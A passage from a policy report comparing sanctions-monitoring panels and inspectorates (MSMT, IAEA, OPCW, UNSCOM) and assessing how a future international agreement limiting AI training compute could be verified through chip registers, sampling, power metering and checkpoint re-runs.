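The MSMT adopted only part of this plan. It works outside the UN, but governments run it, so its record cannot show whether independent investigators would have won more trust.

The MSMT's members do not present it as the best arrangement. In the *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*, issued with the second report, they urged the Council to restore the panel "in the same strength and structure" as before. They may have good reason to want that structure back, even though Russian and Chinese experts blocked some of the panel's findings. According to Penton-Voak, most UN members learned in detail what the sanctions required of them from the panel's reports, and many improved their customs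 and export controls as a result. A customs chief in a non-aligned country can also cite a UN report more comfortably than one from eleven US-aligned countries.

### Is it illegal?

North Korea called the MSMT's activities "illegal" in January 2026, when the United States was planning a briefing at UN headquarters. It dismissed the group's findings on cyber theft as "a fabricated story based on imagination" and said governments had "recklessly formed" the group outside the UN system, according to Reuters' *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says* (2026). Russia has also rejected the MSMT as an attempt to bypass the Council.

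The charge that the MSMT is illegal is weak. Governments do not need the Council's permission to collect and publish information, and the MSMT does not claim any power over other states. Its findings have no official status, so a government that ignores them breaks no rule, although it would still violate the sanctions if it let a banned shipment through.

Doubts about the MSMT's authority are more serious because they are shared by others besides those it accuses. According to Security Council Report, some Council members appear to feel that the MSMT lacks the standing of a body the Council created. Security Council Report suggests that the MSMT could admit more countries and explain how it operates.

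Nika Pasko, who wrote the Lowy Institute's analysis, also recommended a broader coalition that includes developing countries, because states under sanctions often use them for illicit business. According to WorldECR's *New North Korea sanctions monitoring team faces 'legitimacy' challenges* (2025), she warned that Western governments could stir up anti-Western feeling if they punished companies in such countries on the basis of MSMT findings.

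There is little public evidence of what the MSMT's reports have achieved. Banks can use the names in them, as they did with the panel's reports, and member governments can impose their own sanctions in response. But those governments could have imposed sanctions using their own intelligence. A better test is whether countries outside the coalition act on the findings, and nobody appears to have measured that.

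### A similar body for Iran

Pasko suggested in 2025 that the MSMT could become a model for other deadlocked sanctions regimes. Massoud reported that by 1 October 2026 the United States was promoting a monitoring body for Iran. It would probably also be a coalition outside the UN, because a new body under the Council would face the same two vetoes that ended the Iran panel. No membership or start date is publicly known.

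The United States already has partners for related work. In January 2026 it met 40 countries in Prague to discuss how to apply the restored sanctions on Iran, according to Iran Watch's *Implementation of Iran-Related United Nations Security Council Resolutions* (2026). On 2 October members of the Proliferation Security Initiative, a US-led arrangement for intercepting weapons shipments, promised to share intelligence on Iran more closely, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, partners tighten efforts to block weapons transfers to Iran*. Neither group has committed to publishing regular findings on violations.

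The MSMT formed nearly seven months after Russia's veto and published its first report 14 months after the veto. At roughly the same pace, a similar body for Iran would start in April 2027 and publish its first report that November.

Its legitimacy would also be weaker. Russia and China voted for the North Korea sanctions, so the MSMT can accuse Russia of breaking rules it helped to adopt, but both countries deny that the Iran sanctions exist. By October 2026, the United States had also been at war with Iran for about six months, so other governments would have reason to wonder whether a US-led monitoring body was serving the war effort.

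### A coalition of chip suppliers

Governments could monitor AI chips in the same way. A coalition might start with the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them. South Korean companies supply much of the memory, and Dutch and Japanese companies build machines that chip factories need. All except Taiwan already belong to the MSMT. Unlike a UN body, the coalition could admit Taiwan, which would give it easier access to TSMC's records.

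The coalition would begin with far better information than the MSMT has on North Korea. Its members could pass laws requiring their companies to register every sale and resale of chips. They could also stop deliveries and repairs for a buyer whose chips had gone missing. The MSMT's members have almost no trade with North Korea left to cut.

This would be enough for a country that has no chip industry and wants to keep buying. Suppose a company there orders 20,000 chips for a new data centre, to arrive in two deliveries of 10,000. The coalition would know every serial number and could make location checks a condition of sale. If the chips in the first delivery were not where the company said they would be, the coalition could withhold the second. It would not need the consent of the host government or the Security Council.

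Smugglers would try to buy chips through third countries, so the coalition would need help from places such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Their governments may not want to join a group that looks directed against China, a major trading partner. In return for customs records, the suppliers could offer them quicker chip licences and a say in how the coalition investigates.

The coalition's sales records would be too incomplete for monitoring China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in days, but none of its Huawei chips would appear in Nvidia's sales records. The coalition could not count these chips, though it could still photograph the site and watch for Chinese purchases of foreign chipmaking equipment.

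A coalition would not satisfy China if the agreement also limited American companies, because the United States would be judging its own laboratories and only its partners could contradict it. China could form a rival group and publish accusations, but neither side would have to accept the other's evidence. A coalition is therefore suited to controlling the supply of chips to countries outside it, but it could not be the only monitor of limits that the United States and China had both accepted.

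A chip coalition could at least publish evidence that outsiders can test. Any government that trusted the chipmaker's list of keys could check the chips' signed messages. Such evidence would be much better than a claim attributed to an unnamed participating state. The coalition could also publish its rules for approving findings, along with replies from the accused.

Even an agreement with its own joint monitors could use a coalition as a fallback. Each party could hold a copy of the chip register, with the right to keep publishing from it if the joint monitors lost their mandate. A government that blocked the joint body would then lose its influence over the findings without stopping their publication. Russia's veto had the same drawback for Russia, because it removed the Russian expert who could have objected to findings about Russia in later reports.

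## Panels without site access compared with standing inspectorates

A coalition of chip suppliers could learn a great deal from sales records, but its investigators could not enter a data centre if the host government refused. UN panels have the same problem. An inspectorate is a standing technical body with staff, laboratories and an agreed right to enter sites, so it can examine directly what a panel has to infer.

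### Staff, money and rights of entry

The IAEA checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors enter sites under agreements that governments signed in advance. The IAEA reports that 191 states had such an agreement in force in June 2025, and that in 2023 its staff spent 14,302 days in the field and maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras. An eight-member panel has roughly 1,800 working days a year for everything it does.

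The IAEA allotted €171.4 million to nuclear verification for 2026 in *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). The German technology site heise online puts the number of IAEA inspectors at 350 in *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*. By comparison, eight panel experts paid the top UN fee would cost about $1.7 million, plus travel and support.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is smaller, with about 500 staff and a budget of roughly €80–90 million a year. In 2023 it confirmed that the United States had destroyed the last of the world's declared chemical weapons.

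| | UN panel | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Council resolution | Agreement with each state | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Laboratories | None | Its own in Austria, plus partners | Its own in the Netherlands, plus partners |
| Right to enter | By invitation only | Declared sites, and others where a state has accepted an Additional Protocol | Declared sites, and any other site if a member state requests it |
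| Term | Usually about a year | Permanent | Permanent |
| Who can end it | Any permanent member, at renewal | No single state | No single state |

A government that cannot veto an inspectorate can still withhold its contributions. Members had not paid €124.2 million of the IAEA's regular budget for 2025, nearly a third of the total, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. A government can also leave the treaty, as North Korea did, or deny inspectors access, as Iran has done.

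### What access added in Iraq

After the 1991 war, the Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Iraq accepted both as a condition of the ceasefire, so their powers were much greater than any government is likely to grant voluntarily.

The IAEA had inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites before the 1991 Gulf War and missed a large secret programme at other sites. That June, guards at a military base near Falluja refused to let inspectors in. Two of them climbed a water tower and saw trucks leaving with large machines for enriching uranium. Their colleagues photographed the convoy while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme the following month.

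UNSCOM uncovered Iraq's biological weapons programme partly through trade records, much as a panel would. Suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Inspectors had also visited the Al Hakam plant, which Iraq said made animal feed. When UNSCOM confronted Iraq with the imports in 1995, Iraq admitted producing biological weapons agents. Inspectors supervised the demolition of Al Hakam the next year. UNSCOM also oversaw the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agent.

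UNSCOM borrowed most of its inspectors from governments and relied on governments for intelligence. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying and had stopped cooperating months earlier, so the reports did not cause the breakdown, but they made it very hard to argue that UNSCOM should return. In December 1999 the Council replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), whose inspectors were UN employees.

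UNMOVIC started work in Iraq on 27 November 2002 and withdrew in March 2003, just before the US-led invasion. In that time, about 100 inspectors carried out 731 inspections, or between six and seven a day, at 411 sites, 88 of which UN inspectors had never visited before. UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, told the Council in February that he had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance where the inspectors were going. The inspectors took more than 300 chemical and biological samples and tested most of them in Baghdad. They also found that one type of missile exceeded the permitted range, and supervised the destruction of about 70 of these missiles.

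UNMOVIC found no active weapons programmes, and the Iraq Survey Group later confirmed that there had been none. But Blix could not rule out hidden stocks, because Iraq had not fully accounted for its old weapons. Inspectors can give governments better evidence, but governments can act without waiting for it, as the United States and its allies did when they invaded Iraq.

UNMOVIC's mandate also had no end date, so it lasted until the Council voted to close it in June 2007, four years after the invasion. A permanent member could have vetoed the closure, whereas Russia used its veto to end the North Korea panel.

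### North Korea since 2009

IAEA inspectors lived at North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex from November 1994 to December 2002, and again from July 2007 to April 2009. They could see that the sealed plants stayed shut.

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. IAEA inspectors took samples from the plant on their early visits, and the agency's laboratories found signs of several operations, which satellite images could not have shown. North Korea had therefore probably produced more plutonium than it had declared.

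North Korea expelled the inspectors in April 2009. In November 2010 it showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a new uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon. The North Koreans had installed the plant in an existing building at the site where the inspectors had been living.

Since then the IAEA has watched mainly by satellite. In its *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024), the IAEA inferred that a reactor had started because warm water was melting ice in the river beside it, but it could not confirm what any of the facilities were doing. According to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026), the agency identified another enrichment plant at Yongbyon in August 2026, with room for up to 28 groups of centrifuges. It did so by comparing satellite images with North Korean state media photographs of a visit by Kim Jong Un. The IAEA therefore knew about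 the interior only because North Korea had chosen to show it.

### Iran's unverified uranium

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation, and in November 2025 it cancelled the inspection agreement it had signed that September.

In its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA reported that it could not provide any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. Its last estimate, for the day the attacks began, was 9,874.9 kilograms, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent.

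The IAEA aims to check such material every month, as it reminded Iran (IAEA, 2025). By mid-November 2026 it had missed about 17 monthly checks. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, had told the board in June that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the material at the bombed sites (IAEA, 2026). This meant that the record normally built from seals, cameras and visits had a gap, which new inspections might not be able to fill.

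The IAEA also knows very little about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing started, and the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Satellite images have shown regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles carried.

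Iran says monitoring talks cannot proceed while the United States threatens further attacks (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The danger is real, since the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. But Iran has let inspectors into its Bushehr power plant twice since then, and France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States argue that this shows it can arrange visits when it wants to (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). They accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the IAEA's board on 19 November (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

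An inspectorate therefore also depends on the host government's consent, but it keeps two advantages after the government withdraws it. First, refusing entry breaks a legal duty, while ignoring a panel's letter usually does not. Second, earlier inspections provide a baseline. The IAEA had verified all but 8 of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium, so other governments know roughly how much Iran has to account for.

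### Checking chips at random

Inspectors could choose AI chips at random from the owners' declarations and ask to see each one, instead of examining every chip in a country. A panel without site access could not do this. Remote signals from chips would be a partial substitute, but only for chips that have a cryptographic key and an owner willing to connect them.

Suppose 5 per cent of the declared chips are missing. Each check then has a 95 per cent chance of landing on a chip that is where it should be. If inspectors check n chips, the chance that they find at least one gap is:

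1 − 0.95^n

With 59 checks this comes to just over 95 per cent. The number of checks needed depends heavily on the share of chips that is missing but hardly at all on the total number of chips, so 59 would do for a country with 100,000 chips or 10 million.

| Share of declared chips missing | Checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The last row is the most relevant to a large country. If such a country declared 10 million chips, the 10,000 needed for a month-long run of 10^25 FLOP would be 0.1 per cent of them. Inspectors could make 2,995 checks in a year because they could make many in one visit.

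The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise a gap when they see one. If replicas fooled them half the time, 59 checks would find a gap only 78 per cent of the time. Inspectors would therefore need to make each chip sign a message. Owners must also be unable to move chips between sites from one check to the next. A smuggler would probably take whole servers, so checking all eight chips in one server would be worth little more than checking one.

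Some gaps in a remote register would have innocent explanations, such as a broken chip, and inspectors could resolve many of these false alarms by asking to see the chip.

Neither a chip register nor sampling can find chips that nobody declared. The IAEA missed Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme before 1991 for the same reason. It responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places. In 2023, however, 48 of the 190 states with safeguards agreements did not have an Additional Protocol in force.

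Under a planned nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia, inspectors already on a declared site could demand to see any part of it at two hours' notice, but they would have no such right anywhere else, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. Even with wider access, inspectors take years to confirm that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. By June 2026 the IAEA had reached that conclusion for only 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others that had accepted the Additional Protocol, according to the EEAS.

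### Proposals for an AI inspectorate

One of the most detailed proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body to coordinate the restrictions and the checks. Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, and those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

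Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips. Occasional visits would be inadequate given their threshold. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 chips would complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in less than three days, so a monthly inspection could easily miss it.

The 16-chip limit looks well chosen for the ban at 10^24 FLOP, which sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach. It looks less suitable for the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, which they would reach in 18 days. A hundred such groups working together could reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days, so inspectors would also have to look for linked small sites.

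Continuous inspection would take far more people than the IAEA has. Suppose a country keeps 10 million chips in 1,000 data centres, each with two inspectors on duty around the clock. Covering one post takes about five people, so the country would need about 10,000 inspectors. At $150,000 each, they would cost $1.5 billion a year, or 0.3 per cent of what the chips cost at $50,000 apiece. Recruiting that many people would probably be harder than funding them. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips would eventually reduce the number of inspections.

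*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sets limits similar to those in the MIRI proposal but has different decision rules. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of MIRI's leaders. The draft would create an agency with a 15-member council, on which the five permanent members of the Security Council would have seats but no vetoes. A majority could order a challenge inspection, a visit to a site that a government has not declared or is suspected of misusing. In the MIRI proposal, the governing council would start with only the United States and China, so a majority would need both.

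The OPCW's rule favours inspectors more than either. When a state requests a challenge inspection, it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it. Yet no state is known to have requested one since the convention took effect in 1997, probably because a request amounts to a public accusation. An AI agreement could require a fixed number of challenge inspections each year and choose some of the sites by lot, so that a visit would imply much less about the host.

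Both drafts are a long way from adoption. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist.

### Trade secrets, security and sovereignty

Companies would worry that inspectors might take chip designs, training methods or the models themselves. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their proposal. The usual solution is managed access, which the chemical weapons treaty allows. The host can cover equipment, switch off screens and limit tests to whether a banned substance is present. AI inspectors could similarly count chips and check signatures without seeing what was on the chips.

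That reply is much weaker for training runs. Under the draft treaty, a developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit all its training code in advance and let the agency's staff examine the data under supervision. The agency would log access and could share information only if it found a violation. Despite these safeguards, a rival could obtain the information by recruiting one member of staff.

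Governments also have a strong security objection to standing inspectorates. UNSCOM's history shows that a state can use inspectors to gather intelligence for itself, and Iran complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. To reduce this risk, an AI inspectorate could employ its own staff, as UNMOVIC did, let hosts examine the inspectors' equipment, and keep all recordings on site. Declaring the location of a large data centre would reveal little, because it is already visible in satellite images. But inspectors who came every day would learn about its power supply, cooling and network, and this information would help anyone planning to sabotage it.

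Existing practice partly answers the sovereignty objection, because the United States and China accept OPCW inspections. The nuclear precedent is less encouraging. The five permanent members of the Security Council have nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections only at sites they offer.

Military data centres would be the hardest case. If the agreement exempted them, a government could move a prohibited run to one. Limiting each exempt site to 1 megawatt would not be enough, since that could power about 700 chips, which could complete 10^24 FLOP in roughly six weeks. The parties would have to allow some form of managed access to these sites or accept a large gap in the agreement.

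### Could a panel come first?

A panel could start work within months, because governments would not have to admit inspectors. It could trace smuggled chips and compare sales with declarations while the parties negotiated rights of entry. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that the IAEA began in 1957, more than a decade before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it now helps to verify.

Governments might set up a panel and never move on to inspections. A panel would let them say that someone was monitoring the agreement, and a government planning to cheat would have extra time to hide chips before inspectors arrived. The agreement could reduce this risk by fixing the date on which inspections start, so that delaying them would require a new decision by all the parties.

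A panel would remain useful after inspectors arrived, because it could look for the undeclared sites that sampling misses. Scher and colleagues propose finding chips through supply chain records, open sources, power use, whistleblowers and intelligence, and panels already have experience with most of these. If a panel discovered that a distributor's 5,000 chips had gone to an undeclared warehouse, it could ask for a challenge inspection there. UNSCOM discovered Iraq's biological weapons programme by combining evidence from outside sources with evidence from inspections.

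UNSCOM's experience is also a reason to keep the panel's staff separate from the inspectors. The panel could receive intelligence from governments and pass the inspectors only an address and the reason for suspicion. The inspectors would then have less to leak and no need for contact with intelligence agencies. A host government might still call them spies, but it would find it harder to get evidence.

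## Monitoring traded goods compared with monitoring AI training

Inspectors can confirm that all of an owner's 10,000 chips are in the right building and still not know what the chips have been computing. UN panels have seldom faced this problem, because most of the violations they investigate are sales and deliveries.

### Why goods leave better evidence

A shipment that crosses a border leaves records with parties such as the seller, carrier, customs services and banks. Governments can also seize the cargo. When one intercepted the Glocom radios in 2016, the North Korea panel could open the boxes, read the air waybill and look up the sender. Such evidence can last for years. The pressure transmitters in the Unha-3 rocket still led to a buyer in Taiwan long after the sale.

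A training run can take place inside one building, without anything crossing a border, and the operator holds nearly all the records. The run produces a file and leaves the chips looking the same as before. If nobody recorded what the chips were doing, investigators may later have little evidence beyond the model itself and what the staff remember.

Panels have investigated some activities as well as goods. North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts were recorded on a public ledger. In the case of the Kargu-2 drone in Libya, it was impossible to tell from the wreckage whether a person or the software had chosen the target. AI training is closer to the drone case, because the evidence is in data that the operator controls.

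A compute threshold adds another difficulty because training breaks the rule only when its cumulative total passes the limit. North Korea's fuel cap works in the same way, but governments could at least count the tankers, whereas nobody outside a data centre can count the computing operations inside it.

### How long a training run takes

The size of a training run depends on four numbers:

total FLOP = chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

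Suppose each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and the run uses 40 per cent of that capacity. Together, 10,000 chips would perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so a run of 10^24 FLOP would take 250,000 seconds, or about 3 days. The last two columns of the table below show the smallest installation that could finish each run within six months, assuming each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts.

| Size of run | Time on 100 chips | Time on 10,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in six months | Power needed |
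|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 days | 3 days | 160 | 0.2 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 8 years | 29 days | 1,600 | 2 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 79 years | 290 days | 16,000 | 22 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 790 years | 8 years | 160,000 | 220 MW |

A cluster of 10,000 chips could complete about 60 training runs of 10^24 FLOP in the six months between two of the North Korea panel's half-yearly reports. A run of 10^26 FLOP on the same chips would take more than six months but less than a year, so at least one half-yearly report would come out during the run, but the run could start and finish between two annual reports.

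A government can still use a late report on a shipment to seize the goods or stop the next delivery. If a report on a training run comes late, the operator already has the model and may have copied it, though the report can still lead to penalties. An AI monitor would therefore need to receive data continuously, even if it published findings only twice a year.

The threshold also determines whether outsiders could find the site. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge in *How to Catch a GPU* that most sites of about 10 megawatts or more can be detected, mainly by satellite, if the owner does not try to hide them. On that basis, a site large enough to complete 10^26 FLOP in six months would probably be detectable, but one that could complete only 10^25 FLOP in that time might not be.

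### Power use

An early proposal by Yonadav Shavit in 2023 was to track chips from the factory onward and re-run parts of declared training runs. Researchers have since tested several ways to check what chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into checking that declared computing was what the operator said it was and checking that there was no undeclared computing, either on known chips or at hidden sites.

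Power meters mainly help find undeclared computing on known chips. Chips that train a model together alternate between calculating, which uses a lot of power, and exchanging results, which uses less. The cycle takes about a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a single meter on a data centre's electricity supply could pick up this cycle. In five-minute observations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that the operator did not try to conceal, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

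At that rate, each site would produce about three false alarms a day. With a whole day's observations combined, only 3 of 2,000 sites without a dominant training run raised a false alarm.

All these sites were simulated, however, because the researchers had no power records from a real data centre with many chips. The method detects a rhythm in power use that is typical of training, but some other kinds of computing have a similar rhythm, so an alarm would justify an inspection but not a public accusation. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, so a utility's billing records, which usually have one reading every 15 minutes or every hour, would not be enough.

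A probe on an individual chip's power supply gives a more detailed signal. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports that such a probe can distinguish training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used recordings of only permitted work to build a monitor that flagged anything that looked different. On one Nvidia H200 chip running a small model, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

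If 10,000 chips each produced false alarms at that rate, inspectors would face about 27,000 a day. The rate is uncertain because it rests on a single alarm, but inspectors would need some way to combine the signals. A large training run uses thousands of chips at once, so inspectors could limit investigations to cases where many probes raised the alarm together.

The method also depends on an honest and complete recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor's alarm was on during almost all idle periods, which inspectors would notice. A corrupted recording was more dangerous, because the monitor could miss training while appearing to work normally. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely.

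Both kinds of meter require access to the site and would need trials in working data centres before an agreement could rely on them. A panel without access might obtain electricity bills, which can sometimes rule out a violation. On the assumptions above, a run of 10^25 FLOP uses about 9.7 gigawatt-hours. A site that used only 2 gigawatt-hours in a year could not have completed that run alone, unless its chips were nearly five times as efficient as assumed.

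### Wiring and network traffic

During training, chips have to keep exchanging updates to the model. For a model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at two bytes each, a full set of updates would be 200 gigabytes. An answer to a user's question is usually a few kilobytes of text.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes limiting training by restricting the connections between chips. Operators would divide their chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside it. The groups could still run models that answer text questions, but they could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would check the cables and install cameras, without needing to see any code.

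Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing equipment, which makes it one of the quicker options. But the limits could also prevent legitimate work that moves a lot of data, such as generating video. They would suit a high threshold better than a low one, because a group of 128 chips would need about six years to reach 10^25 FLOP by itself but only seven and a half months to reach 10^24.

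Inspectors could also monitor the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would compute a hash of everything passing through these cables. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the content. Auditors could later pick hashes at random and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If the operator had misreported 0.1 per cent of the records, 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one.

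The device would make it harder to get a secretly trained model out of the building, but it would not directly detect the training. It would work only if inspectors monitored the building itself. Nobody has built one yet, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

### Logs and saved model states

Developers routinely save a model's state during training so they can restart after a fault. An inspector can load one saved state, repeat the next segment of training and compare the result with the developer's next saved state.

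*SciCheck* (2026) describes a way to stop developers from preparing only the segments that inspectors will check. The developer first commits to a fingerprint of all the saved states, and a random draw then selects the segments to repeat. A segment reproduces, apart from small rounding differences, if the developer actually computed it, but not if the developer skipped the computation.

The computing time and storage needed for checks depend on the length of the segments. Suppose a developer divides a run of 10^25 FLOP into 1,000 segments and fakes 5 per cent of them. As with missing chips, inspectors would need 59 random checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding a fake, and re-running those segments would take 1,000 chips about 17 days. With 100,000 shorter segments, 59 checks would take about four hours, but the developer would have to save 100 times as many states. *SciCheck* reduces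 the storage by choosing which segments to check after each pass through the training data, so that the developer can delete the states not needed for the checks.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that keeps a signed log of every training step and repeats only a few steps. Liu and Sharma tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and it increased the running time of the largest by up to 19 per cent. At that rate, a 29-day run would take five or six days longer. They designed the system to help researchers trust one another's results. A model with a trillion parameters would be about 500 times the size of the largest they tested.

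Access would probably be the main political obstacle to re-running training. The process requires the developer's code, data and saved states, which Scher and Thiergart expect to be among a government's most sensitive secrets. They propose re-running the training in a data centre that both sides trust and reporting only whether the declaration was correct. Baker and colleagues list building such a centre among the tasks still to be finished.

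Re-running can confirm a declared training run, but it cannot show that the operator did nothing else. Auditors would also have to account for all the time the chips were available. If they could account for 95 per cent of it, the other 5 per cent of a 30-day month at a site with 10,000 chips would be enough for about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. At a site with 100,000 chips, 5 per cent of a year would be enough for 6 × 10^25 FLOP, or six training runs at a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The largest data centres would therefore need the most precise accounts.

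### Monitoring built into chips

A chip could count its own operations and sign the total with a cryptographic key. This would come closest to measuring what a compute threshold limits. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters for operations and data transfers, but engineers designed them for debugging, not to resist a dishonest owner.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates tamper-resistant metering as still needing research and development. It cites one estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to put into wide use. If work began in January 2027, they would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035.

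*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) reports that existing chips expose little data that an outsider can trust. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari nevertheless used measurements such as power and memory use to identify training with about 98 per cent accuracy, though detection fell to as low as 43 per cent for some disguised workloads. An inspector would also have to trust that the operator had not altered the measurements.

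Baker and colleagues describe a more ambitious system in which chips would sign certificates recording the code and data used to produce a model. This could give inspectors the clearest view of any method, and they might not need to be on site constantly. But researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

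### What staff know

Interviews are closer to a panel's existing work. Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. Published contributor lists name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Baker and colleagues think interviews and whistleblower programmes could begin with relatively little preparation because they need no new technology.

The effectiveness of interviews is hard to predict. A government could restrict a secret project to a small group of loyal staff, and AI may reduce the number of people a project needs. A witness might also know that a training run took place but not how many FLOP it used. Interviews would therefore be most useful for deciding where to look and which records to request.

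### Why chip counts are an imperfect proxy

Until the technical methods are ready, an AI agreement would have to rely heavily on counting chips. The number of chips a country has limits how much training it could do, but the relationship between chips and dangerous capabilities is changing.

Suppose better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given capability every year. A capability that took 10^25 FLOP would take 10^24 a little over three years later, and a month-long run would need 1,000 chips instead of 10,000. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites would be the first part of enforcement to fail. The cooling equipment at a site with 1,000 H100s looks much like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

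Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of what satellites can find rests on a single analysis of public data, which identified every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones in its sample. Intelligence agencies may do better. Untraced chips are also a concern. Researchers have linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million might remain unaccounted for after further work. That would be 100 times the number needed for a month-long run of 10^25 FLOP.

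Developers can also spread training over several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that, as the techniques improve, clusters of a few thousand chips each could together complete a large training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that power and network use at each site may then resemble ordinary computing. A rule that applied only to individual sites would miss such a run, so an agreement would have to apply to the total computing that went into a model.

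A company that rents out chips may be in a different country from the people using them. Ansari thinks monitors could already use cloud companies' rental records. But each company's records cover only its own customers, and they leave out chips that companies own and use themselves. A monitor would need legal authority to combine records from several countries.

A trained model is even easier to move than rented computing. The 200-gigabyte model described above could cross a 10-gigabit connection in less than three minutes. The recipient would not need the chips used to train it, and could modify it with much less computation than the original training took. The November 2025 draft agreement addresses this with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training, a tenth of its limit for a full run.

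The same chips can train models and run them. A model can sometimes solve harder problems if it computes for longer before answering, so its abilities do not depend only on its training. Scher and Thiergart expect substantial danger to come from running or modifying existing models. *Beyond Training* adds that many small deployments may together use as much computing power as a single large one. A limit on training runs would not cover these uses.

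Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could indefinitely prevent violations at a fixed level of computation. They think verification could instead be used to oversee the most advanced AI while governments prepare defences against capabilities that will later become cheap.

### Which tasks a panel could do

The division below assumes that a panel has cooperation from some companies and governments but no right to enter data centres.

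| Who could do it | Task | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
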